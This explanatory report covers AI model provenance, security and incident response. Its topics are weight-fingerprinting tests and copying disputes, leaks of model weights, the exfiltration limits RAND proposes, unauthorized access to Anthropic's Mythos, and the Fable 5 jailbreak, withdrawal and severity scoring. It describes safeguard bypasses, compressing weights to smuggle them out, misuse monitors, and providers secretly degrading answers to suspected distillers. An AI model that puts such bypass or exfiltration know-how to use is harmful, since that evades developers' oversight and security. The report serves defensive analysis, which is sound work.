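2. It finds the rotation that best aligns one model's table with the other's.
3. It finds the simple reordering of the n columns that comes closest to that rotation, and gives the agreement a score c. A perfect match scores n.
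4. It calculates the chance of a score this high between unrelated models, allowing for all the possible reorderings:

p ≤ n! × exp(−c² / 2)

Zhang and Goldstein gave a small Qwen model a completely new vocabulary and trained it on another 12 billion tokens. With n = 896 and c = 325.9, the p-value was about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. If the test's assumptions are right, a p-value this small rules out chance, but a file could still have been mislabelled.

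MDIR classified every pair correctly in a standard benchmark. Zhang and Goldstein trained four models from two random starting points on two sets of data. Two models matched if they had the same starting point and not otherwise, regardless of their data. The test can therefore distinguish shared weights from shared data. But it would also match two models that shared only a random starting point, even if neither had copied anything the other had learned.

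Weight tests don't normally detect distillation, because the new model doesn't start from the original model's weights. A model can also get its starting weights from one model and be trained on the answers of another. For example, DeepSeek made some of its distilled models by training Qwen models on DeepSeek-R1's answers. A weight comparison should link these models to Qwen, while Rawat and colleagues' test correctly linked them to DeepSeek-R1.

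Some other weight fingerprints can produce false accusations. *SELF* (2025) found that one older method, REEF, gives false positives depending on which texts the investigator uses. With another, HuRef, a dishonest accuser could choose inputs that raised the similarity between two unrelated models from 28% to 95%, without changing either model. An accused company should therefore be able to repeat the test with inputs that its accuser didn't choose.

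Newer methods avoid this by using no inputs. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates a fingerprint from one type of weight table alone, but leaves merged models and accidental matches in large collections for further study. Accidental matches could become a serious problem because a collection of 10,000 models contains about 50 million pairs, so even a one-in-a-million chance of a false match for each pair would produce about 50 false matches.

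The table shows which explanations could account for a positive result from each kind of test.

| Positive result | Access needed | Copied weights | Distillation | Shared data or public text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives another developer's name | Chat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Similar style or mistakes | Chat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An equality test finds a convincing match | Chat | Yes, if nearly unchanged | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
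| The suspect predicts one teacher unusually well | Probabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it includes the teacher's writing |
| It remembers data in the same random order | Probabilities | Yes | Possibly | Very unlikely |
| The final-layer signature matches | Probabilities or rankings | Yes, if that layer is unchanged | No | No |
| The weights align | Weights | Yes | No | No |

A relay could also produce any of these results except the last.

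### Llama3-V and the ancient characters

In 2024, a small team released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Critics accused the team of copying a Chinese model from the MiniCPM series. MiniCPM's makers had trained their model to read rare ancient Chinese characters, using labels they had made themselves and never published. Llama3-V could read the characters too, and MiniCPM's makers said it made the same mistakes as their own model.

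The characters served as an accidental canary. Because their labels were private, shared public data was no longer a plausible explanation. Distillation was still possible, because anyone could download the MiniCPM model and ask it to read pictures of the characters. But a team building a general image model would have had little reason to collect those particular answers, so copied weights were more likely.

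Both models openly used Meta's Llama 3 as their language component, so matching weights there would not have been evidence of copying from MiniCPM. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method can show that several models are related but not which was derived from which. An investigator would have had to compare the parts that MiniCPM's makers had added or changed.

Two of Llama3-V's developers apologised in June 2024 and withdrew the model. The characters were the most persuasive public clue, but the apology settled the case.

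### Pangu and the curves that matched

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, although Huawei had presented Pangu as its own work. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many specialised parts and uses only some of them for each token. Developers can make one by copying and expanding an ordinary model, a process called upcycling.

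Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely numbers are spread, for four types of weight table in each layer. This gave four curves per model, showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

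In Zhang and Goldstein's benchmark, the method detected 99.2% of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones, a likelihood ratio of about 99. It also identified an earlier model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from one of its own. But Yoon and colleagues tested it on no other documented case of upcycling, and the benchmark leaves out several kinds of major structural change.

The statistic also discards most of the information in the weights. Each curve has only one point per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so a high correlation is less surprising than it would be with independent points. Yoon and colleagues say that the curves partly reflect a model's design and training methods, so two companies with similar methods could get similar curves without sharing weights. Models within the Qwen family had correlations of up to 0.9.

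Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied in July 2025 that it had made Pangu by further training another company's model. Others questioned whether similar curves were enough to prove copying. The accusers weakened their case by speculating about Huawei's motives and by giving Pangu's claimed training data as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another.

No clue settled the case as the apology had settled Llama3-V's. The correlation is a good reason to suspect copied weights, but it doesn't rule out a similar design. Distillation is a poor explanation, because training on Qwen's answers would not normally reproduce the spread of its weights. A test that aligns individual weights would be much more convincing, and anyone can run one because both companies published their models. The experiment with the small Qwen model showed that Pangu's different vocabulary needn't prevent this. In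 a later comparison of 25 models, Zhang and Goldstein listed Pangu's origin as unclear.

### Composer 2 and the model identifier

The coding company Cursor released Composer 2 in 2026. Developers soon reported that an identifier in the service's traffic contained the name of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. This was much better evidence than a chatbot's claim about its own identity, because a company has no obvious reason to name its model after a competitor's. Still, someone could leave an old identifier in place or type the wrong one.

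Cursor confirmed that it had started from an open model and trained it further. Faisal (2026) also reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Cursor has since told two US House committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

Cursor did use another company's weights, but Moonshot said Cursor had access to Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. The identifier revealed where the model came from, and Cursor confirmed it. Only the companies' agreement could show whether the use was licensed, because authorised and unauthorised copies of the same weights look identical in every test.

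## How leaks of model weights have come to light

In the best-documented leaks of model weights, someone posted the files online for anyone to download. The owners didn't have to detect a secret copy, but people still had to work out whether the files were genuine and who had released them.

### NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu

In October 2022, NovelAI, which sells a service that writes stories and draws anime-style pictures, announced that an intruder had broken into its code repositories on the 6th. Files said to contain its image models spread from the message board 4chan at about the same time. The announcement mentioned software and source code but not weights. In what became known as the Hello Asuka test, people who downloaded the files entered a fixed prompt and settings to check whether they got the same picture of an anime character as everyone else. A match showed that they had the same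 working model, but not where it came from.

NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, was more specific in a takedown notice it sent to Google on 12 November, five weeks after the break-in. Anlatan objected to the distribution of leaked NovelAI checkpoints (files of saved weights), according to the copy of the notice on *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The notice is good confirmation because Anlatan could compare the files with its own and had little reason to claim someone else's.

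Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers and others whose applications it approved. About a week later, on 3 March, a torrent of the files appeared on 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. AI researcher Matthew Di Ferrante compared them with the official copy and found them identical. Files that large don't match by accident, so the comparison confirmed the leak without Meta's help. Boughedda reports for Investing.com that Meta's spokesperson didn't deny the leak when the news site Vice asked about it.

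The torrent reportedly also contained, by mistake, the download link Meta had sent the leaker. If Meta gave each applicant a different link, it could look up who had received this one. That would be a strong lead but not proof, because applicants can share a link or have it stolen.

The miqu leak was harder to identify because the files had an unfamiliar name. In late January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that it used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French developer. The Decoder reports that in most early tests the model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, and that in one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. Some users guessed that Mistral had leaked the model on purpose, according to VentureBeat, while others suspected an employee or a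 customer.

These clues were suggestive but fairly weak, because any developer can copy a prompt format and a high score doesn't identify who trained a model. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the check that had settled the LLaMA case, because they had no official copy to compare against.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, ended the speculation on 31 January, about three days after the files appeared. He said in a post quoted by TechBriefly (2024) that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. Comparing weights would therefore have linked miqu to Llama 2, which anyone could download, and might have led investigators away from Mistral.

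Mensch also said that the leaked copy carried a watermark, but he did not explain how the watermark worked. If Mistral had marked each customer's copy differently, it could have traced the leak to one customer from the files alone. According to Mensch, the leaked model finished training on the day Mistral released its first model, in September 2023. A customer's employee could therefore have had the weights for up to four months before posting them.

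| Leak | First public clue | Time from clue to confirmation | What confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | The company announced a break-in, and files appeared on 4chan | Five weeks at most | The owner's takedown notice |
| LLaMA, 2023 | A torrent appeared on 4chan | Less than a week | A researcher's comparison with an official copy |
| miqu, 2024 | An unknown model resembled Mistral's | About three days | The chief executive's statement |

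### Why public leaks reveal little about quiet theft

These cases became public because the people who had the files shared them. A spy or a competitor would keep them secret, so the table is not evidence that owners usually discover leaks within days.

The best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026 exposed source code rather than model weights. In March 2026, Anthropic published 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, because of a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* reports that Suno, which makes an AI music generator, discovered in November 2025 that someone had obtained some of its source code. The breach became public only in mid-2026.

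In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach in April 2023. The company didn't tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to have no government ties. News reports revealed the breach in 2024.

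There is no report that the Suno or OpenAI hackers took weights. But outsiders learned of both breaches many months after the companies did, and could learn of a weight theft just as late. When a company reports no theft, outsiders can't tell whether its weights are safe, it is keeping a theft quiet, or it hasn't noticed one.

### What a quiet theft might leave behind

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed more than 30 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which defines five security levels according to the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND concluded that nobody could reach level 5 at the time.

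The earliest sign of a theft would probably be in the storage records. Even at level 1, RAND expects a log of which account opened the weights and when. Engineers open and copy weights for many legitimate reasons, so an unfamiliar entry alone is weak evidence of theft. At level 3, several people, including a senior executive, have to approve each full copy. A copy with no matching approval is much stronger evidence, because honest engineers would rarely make one.

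The log is useful only if the provider knows where all its copies are. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. Copying them from a laptop would leave no entry in the central log. An intruder using an authorised employee's account would leave an entry, but it would look like ordinary work unless the time, place or amount of data was unusual.

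Colleagues sometimes notice an insider first. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That figure leaves out thieves who were never caught and doesn't show how many honest employees behave the same way, so it isn't enough to calculate a likelihood ratio.

The thief also has to get the weights out. At level 3, RAND recommends watching for anomalies that include sudden increases in traffic, long connections and large outputs that people can't read. Unreadable output is a useful clue on a server that normally sends text, but much less so on a network where engineers regularly move model files between data centres. Decoy weights, a kind of honeypot, may catch an intruder who is still searching, although RAND notes that many experts consider honeypots ineffective.

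After a model's weights have been stolen, the remaining clues are in other people's products. If the thief offers the model under another name, the owner may be able to recognise it by its answers or its final-layer signature, but the owner can't test a copy that the thief runs privately.

A rival's sudden improvement is even weaker evidence, because the rival could have made a discovery, bought more computing power or distilled someone else's model. Suppose 60% of developers with stolen weights would show a sudden improvement within a year, compared with 30% of developers without them. The likelihood ratio is 2, so an initial 2% probability of theft would rise to only about 4%.

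The rival may have stolen ideas instead of weights. According to a follow-up report from RAND, algorithmic insights (the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress) are much harder to contain than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Someone could take the most valuable of them without noticeably increasing traffic.

### How long the weights take to leave

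Weights are unusual among trade secrets because they are so large. RAND estimated in 2024 that some leading models already took up at least a terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). The time needed to copy them is:

time = size of the copy / transfer rate

An ordinary connection of one gigabit per second can transfer a terabyte in about 2.2 hours, so an analyst who reads the overnight alerts in the morning would be too late to stop the transfer.

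RAND suggests limits on outbound data. At level 3, a server where researchers run their own code on the weights might be limited to sending out 400 KB an hour. At level 4, hardware would limit all data leaving a protected site each year to a small share of the weights' size, such as 5%. At level 5, no more than 50 GB a month could leave the isolated network by any route, including disks and paper.

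A thief may not need to take the full terabyte. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that compressing the weights makes them easier to sneak out of a data centre. A compressed model can also be valuable. The leaked copy of miqu stored its numbers less precisely than the original but still impressed users. RAND recommends assuming that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its full size, so the table includes a 100 GB copy.

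| Limit on outbound data | Time for 1 TB | Time for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| None, on a connection of one gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 50 GB a month (level 5) | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5% of a 1 TB model a year (level 4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 KB an hour (level 3 example) | 285 years | 29 years |

Level 5 includes all the level 4 controls, although its limit looks looser. Several people also have to approve anything that leaves the isolated network.

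A limit on transfer speed helps detection mainly by giving the provider more time. Suppose a monitor has an independent 1% chance each day of noticing a slow transfer. It would almost certainly miss a theft that took 13 minutes, but it would have about a 45% chance of noticing one that took two months and more than a 99% chance of noticing one that took 20 months. If a thief tries to exceed the limit, the blocked traffic is also a clue. By the time a very slow theft finishes, the model may also be out of date.

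Some of the experts RAND consulted considered these limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. A rough calculation helps explain the concern about disruption. For a 1 TB model, a limit of 5% of its size per year allows about 137 MB of output a day, enough for roughly 68,000 answers of 2 KB each. A popular chatbot sends far more than that, so its provider would have to divide the work among many separately limited sites or accept a higher limit.

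*Prevent Exfiltration*, part of a later standard for level 5, suggests reducing the legitimate traffic instead. For example, a provider could remove a model's hidden reasoning before its answers leave the protected area, or send out only summaries of results. The guidance assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and calls for other controls where they aren't.

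Someone can also get around network limits by carrying a disk out of the building, so RAND recommends regular sweeps for unauthorised devices at level 3 and a ban on phones, laptops and memory sticks near the weights at level 4.

### Fireworks and the missing mention of weights

Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, disclosed two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company discovered the first on 6 October. A criminal group had stolen account and billing information, as well as secrets such as keys and passwords that give access to other systems.

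The second incident began on 23 October with an attack on a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, the intruders reached those machines through the company and ran their own program on them. They gained access to internal data, billing information, invoices, payment histories, datasets and other AI-related data.

Greig's report doesn't mention model weights. This is some evidence that the intruders didn't take any, because companies usually list the most serious losses. But it isn't conclusive, since Greig's phrase "other AI-related data" could include weights, and investigations often find more losses later. Many of the models Fireworks runs are open-weight, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing copies that anyone can download. Stealing versions that customers had trained on their own data would be more serious.

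Customers found out gradually. The software company Notion learned of the incident on 2 November. Four days later, Fireworks told it that the intruders might have accessed customer data. Notion could disconnect its systems and delete the data it kept with Fireworks, but it depended on Fireworks to find out what the intruders had already taken.

Fireworks linked the breaches to a wave of attacks called LLMjacking, in which criminals take over a company's access to AI models. Google's security staff found that victims' fraudulent charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day. Victims tend to discover this kind of theft from their bills. But someone who steals weights pays for their own computers, so the theft doesn't appear on the owner's bill.

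### Mythos and access through a contractor

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had restricted to about 40 companies because of its hacking abilities. Outsiders gained access to it the same day, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). They belonged to a group on the chat service Discord that looked for information about unreleased AI models.

The group gained access to Mythos without breaking into Anthropic's servers. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that the group guessed the model's web address from the format of Anthropic's earlier ones and from details leaked in a breach at Mercor, an AI training company. According to The Next Web, someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor also appears to have helped.

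The public learned of the access on 21 April, two weeks after the announcement, when Bloomberg published the group's account. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* describes Bloomberg's report. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was "investigating a report" of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The wording suggests the company learned of the problem from the report, but it may have suspected something earlier.

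The logs may have contained few obvious clues. The group said it used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity, so classifiers that detect attempted hacking would have had little to flag. Its requests also came through an environment authorized to use the model. Connections from unfamiliar places, or questions unrelated to the contractor's work, would have been better clues, but even those are hard to judge when many people share access. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and that a leak was bound to happen.

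The group stole access to Mythos, but nothing in the reports suggests that it obtained the weights. Its members could query the model only while Anthropic's servers accepted their requests. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond the supplier's environment. That statement is reassuring only to the extent that the supplier and Anthropic had logged what the group did.

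## Acting on evidence that falls short of proof

Providers usually have to respond to a suspected attack before they know whether it is real. The attacker may finish while they wait for proof, but if they act on every suspicion, they will ban honest customers and block harmless work. How much evidence they need depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### A threshold for action

Let p be the probability that the attack is real, C the cost of acting when it isn't, and L the loss from failing to act when it is. A provider that acts can expect to lose (1 − p) × C, and one that does nothing can expect to lose p × L. Acting is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

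p > C / (C + L)

If L is 19 times C, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Nineteen out of twenty suspicions at that threshold would be false, but acting on all of them would be no worse for the provider than ignoring them all.

L should include only the loss that the response would prevent. If an operator quickly replaces banned accounts, a ban might prevent only a fifth of the damage, which would reduce L from 19 times C to 3.8 times C and raise the threshold to 21%. Some responses also do the same harm whether or not the attack is real. Withdrawing a model, for example, takes it away from honest customers in either case, so the provider should subtract that harm from L.

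### Responses of rising cost

The ratios in this table are invented, for an attack that would do moderate damage.

| Response | Main cost if the suspicion is wrong | L compared with C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer watching | Staff time and some loss of privacy | 199 times | 0.5% |
| New classifier | Blocked harmless requests | 19 times | 5% |
| Account ban | A customer loses the service until an appeal succeeds | 4 times | 20% |
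| Secretly altered answers | A customer relies on worse answers without knowing it | 2 times | 33% |
| Public accusation | Harm to an innocent company, and possible legal or diplomatic trouble | a quarter | 80% |
| Withdrawal of the model | Every customer loses it | a ninth | 90% |

The order isn't fixed. If the attack were a thousand times more damaging, the threshold for withdrawal would fall below 1%.

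*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an inexpensive way to monitor conversations more closely at Anthropic. After each answer, the software prompts Claude to assess whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier had picked out, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one conversation in a thousand were high-priority and the rest were harmless, about 9% of flags would be correct. A flag would then justify having someone read the conversation, but not banning the account. The 94% figure measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it doesn't account for misuse that both missed.

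A new classifier affects every user, but a provider can reduce the harm from the classifier's mistakes. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. An honest programmer whose request is blocked by mistake still gets an answer, though from a weaker model.

Public accusations are harder to undo than bans. Fox News reports the argument that naming the labs could prompt government action or at least get the companies to engage. A provider can also require different amounts of evidence for different claims. In February, Anthropic publicly named three companies but said it had no evidence that the Chinese government had directly coordinated their campaigns.

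### Ban at once or keep watching

When a provider bans accounts, their operator learns which ones the provider has found. If the provider keeps watching instead, it can find more accounts, learn the purpose of the requests and sometimes identify the people involved, but the attack continues in the meantime.

Suppose an extraction campaign uses 1,000 accounts, each collecting 100 answers a day, and the provider has identified 200 of them. If the operator needs three days to replace banned accounts, banning the 200 immediately deprives the campaign of 60,000 answers. If the provider instead watches for a week and identifies 900 accounts in total, banning them then deprives it of 270,000. Waiting is better in this example if the campaign is still running when the week ends, but the ban achieves nothing if the operator already has enough answers by then.

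When each request can do serious harm, a provider should normally cut off access at once and investigate with the records it has. Someone using a model to break into a hospital may need only a day. Leaving access open to watch the user is easier to justify for distillation, where the damage builds up gradually. Anthropic saw MiniMax switch to a new Claude model within a day only because the campaign was still active.

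A provider can also ban some accounts and watch the rest. If accounts that looked unrelated suddenly become busier after the ban, as Alibaba's second pool did, their connection to the banned accounts becomes clearer. The provider still has to save the relevant logs before they are routinely deleted.

### Altering answers without telling the customer

The US agencies' September advisory recommends that providers subtly alter their answers to accounts they suspect of distillation, which would let them keep watching those accounts while reducing what the distiller gains. According to MeriTalk, this is one of three steps the agencies want American AI companies to take immediately, along with better detection and more intelligence sharing.

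According to SecureWorld, the changes could include shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, or variations in style. The agencies advise against telling the account holder about them, because a distiller who knew could move to another account. However, they say providers should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators.

Some of these changes harm innocent customers more than others. The customer still gets a right answer if the reasoning is different but correct, whereas shallower reasoning may introduce a mistake into a contract or a computer program. A provider therefore needs stronger evidence to reduce quality than to vary the style.

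Secrecy also hides the provider's own mistakes. A customer who loses an account will usually complain, and the complaint may show that the suspicion was wrong, but one who gets slightly worse answers may blame the model or leave. Without those complaints, the provider might underestimate how often its detector raises false alarms.

A provider can exempt researchers from altered answers only if it knows who they are. An unregistered evaluator could set off a detector by running a benchmark, receive altered answers and publish a misleading score. Before deploying the alterations, a provider could test them on its own staff's benchmark runs to see how much an innocent evaluator's score would drop.

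Unrelated people can receive the altered answers too, because a suspect account may belong to a reseller proxy whose users include students or programmers. SecureWorld adds that, now that the advice is public, any heavy user may reasonably wonder whether a provider has secretly downgraded their service. That loss of trust is part of C, even if the provider never alters an innocent customer's answers.

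### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The most drastic response so far followed a jailbreak report in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both share an underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, which are meant to prevent the public from using those capabilities.

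Amazon researchers soon found a way past some of the safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it and told them that the researchers had obtained information that could help in cyberattacks. Amazon has not confirmed this, and said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

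On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from both models. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the American security think tank CNAS, says the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

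The administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined. A refusal would have ruled out a less drastic response, such as a new classifier, and left officials to choose between forcing a withdrawal and doing nothing.

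Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* doesn't mention such a request. Anthropic said that the order gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, though Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic may have declined the request because it considered the problem minor. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process. It said that applying the order's standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

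### What the bypass added

Nobody disputed that the Amazon researchers had obtained something Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block, but people disagreed about how much harm it could do.

Anthropic's comparisons suggested that Fable 5 added very little to what other models could already do. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce Fable 5's single demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, although Amazon and the government took part in the wider review of the evidence.

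Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it. She says in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) that the researchers worked with known vulnerabilities and with code in which they had planted flaws. The report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real software. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) quotes her as saying that the researchers had used abilities that defenders need.

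Moussouris also told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had been trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards, so denying that it was a jailbreak seems too strong. Anthropic calls the result a bypass. It says the request fell within a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. More importantly, Moussouris argued that Anthropic couldn't prevent this behaviour without making the model worse at finding bugs.

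Separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute gave more reason for concern. On the day of the release, the institute's Xander Davies said its testers had needed only a few hours to get harmful answers to single questions. After two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to take several harmful steps using software tools. The institute described this as substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak. At the end of June, Anthropic said nobody had yet found one.

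The British results suggest a larger possible loss than Amazon's, because a universal jailbreak could give attackers the abilities that set Mythos apart. But SiliconANGLE reports that it wasn't clear whether the British results had influenced the order. Anthropic had disclosed those results itself when it released the model.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why these differences matter. Suppose that withdrawing the model causes its users 100 units of harm, whether or not the jailbreak is dangerous. If a dangerous jailbreak would cause 1,000 units of additional harm, withdrawal is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds 10%. If attackers could do nearly all of the same damage with other models, the additional harm might be only 50 units, and withdrawal would not be worthwhile even if the developer were certain that the jailbreak worked.

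The decision did considerable harm. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. British MP Tom Tugendhat said dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with the government. If so, officials would have less evidence for the next such decision.

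On the published evidence, the Amazon finding alone did not justify withdrawing the model. Officials may have had other evidence, or feared that the bypass would lead to something worse, but tests on known vulnerabilities were a weak basis for that fear.

### How Fable 5 returned

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier against the reported technique. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

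Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier would handle other techniques, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give a false-alarm rate. The increase in wrongly flagged coding requests is what one would expect if Moussouris's argument is right. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If the researchers thought that of the old safeguards, the case for the withdrawal looks weaker still.

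Later tests supported Anthropic's claims about the new version. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held in July, while testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that somebody has found a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. Passing one test is therefore limited evidence that a model will resist later attacks.

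### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The dispute lasted partly because the AI industry had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. When Anthropic relaunched Fable 5, it proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | The output considerably speeds up even experts |
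| Breadth | The technique works for only a narrow target | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes specialist knowledge | The technique is already public |

In July, Anthropic published a more detailed draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level represents a risk several times greater than the one below. Assessors may raise the result, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it.

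If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell that month would have been dangerous if no other tool could. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

The Amazon bypass would probably score zero or close to it by this standard. However, Anthropic wrote the draft after the dispute, and the criterion that lowers the score most is the one Anthropic relied on in its own defence. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to measure what it adds, but if one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models get lower severity scores even though attackers have more help than before.

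CNAS proposed four somewhat different measures: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the answers are, how many people can obtain or reproduce it, and its depth. Depth means whether it works for one question, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. The British testers' progress from single answers to several steps would have raised the depth score, but Anthropic's draft has no separate criterion for depth.

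0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes another score, from 0 to 10, used by a bounty programme for AI flaws. The share of tested developers whose models are vulnerable makes up 25% of the score, and the share of tested models that are vulnerable makes up 15%. The rest depends on how flexible the technique is and how dangerous its results are. A jailbreak that works on every company's models therefore scores higher, which helps in deciding how many companies to warn.

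The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed its own framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the usual severity score for software vulnerabilities, and reports that it grades a jailbreak's capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

Developers can use scores to choose a response as well as to decide how urgently to act. CNAS suggests responses ranging from fixing one jailbreak, to allowing access only to people with verified identities, to ending public access. It also suggests protecting the likely targets, which could reduce the harm without removing anyone's access. Scores should change as new evidence arrives. If a researcher's secret technique appears on a criminal forum, its discoverability rises, and a response that seemed excessive may become reasonable.

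### Reporting channels and bounties

Reports from researchers can save a provider much of this guesswork, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who work on AI safety research, argue that many researchers have no good way to submit them.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets anyone submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for some jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only through programmes that select their participants and forbid them to disclose findings without permission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes.

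Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. The case shows that a provider can have strong evidence without acting on it, though one case can't establish how xAI handles most reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages some companies from responding, since a record of the report could later help someone prove negligence.

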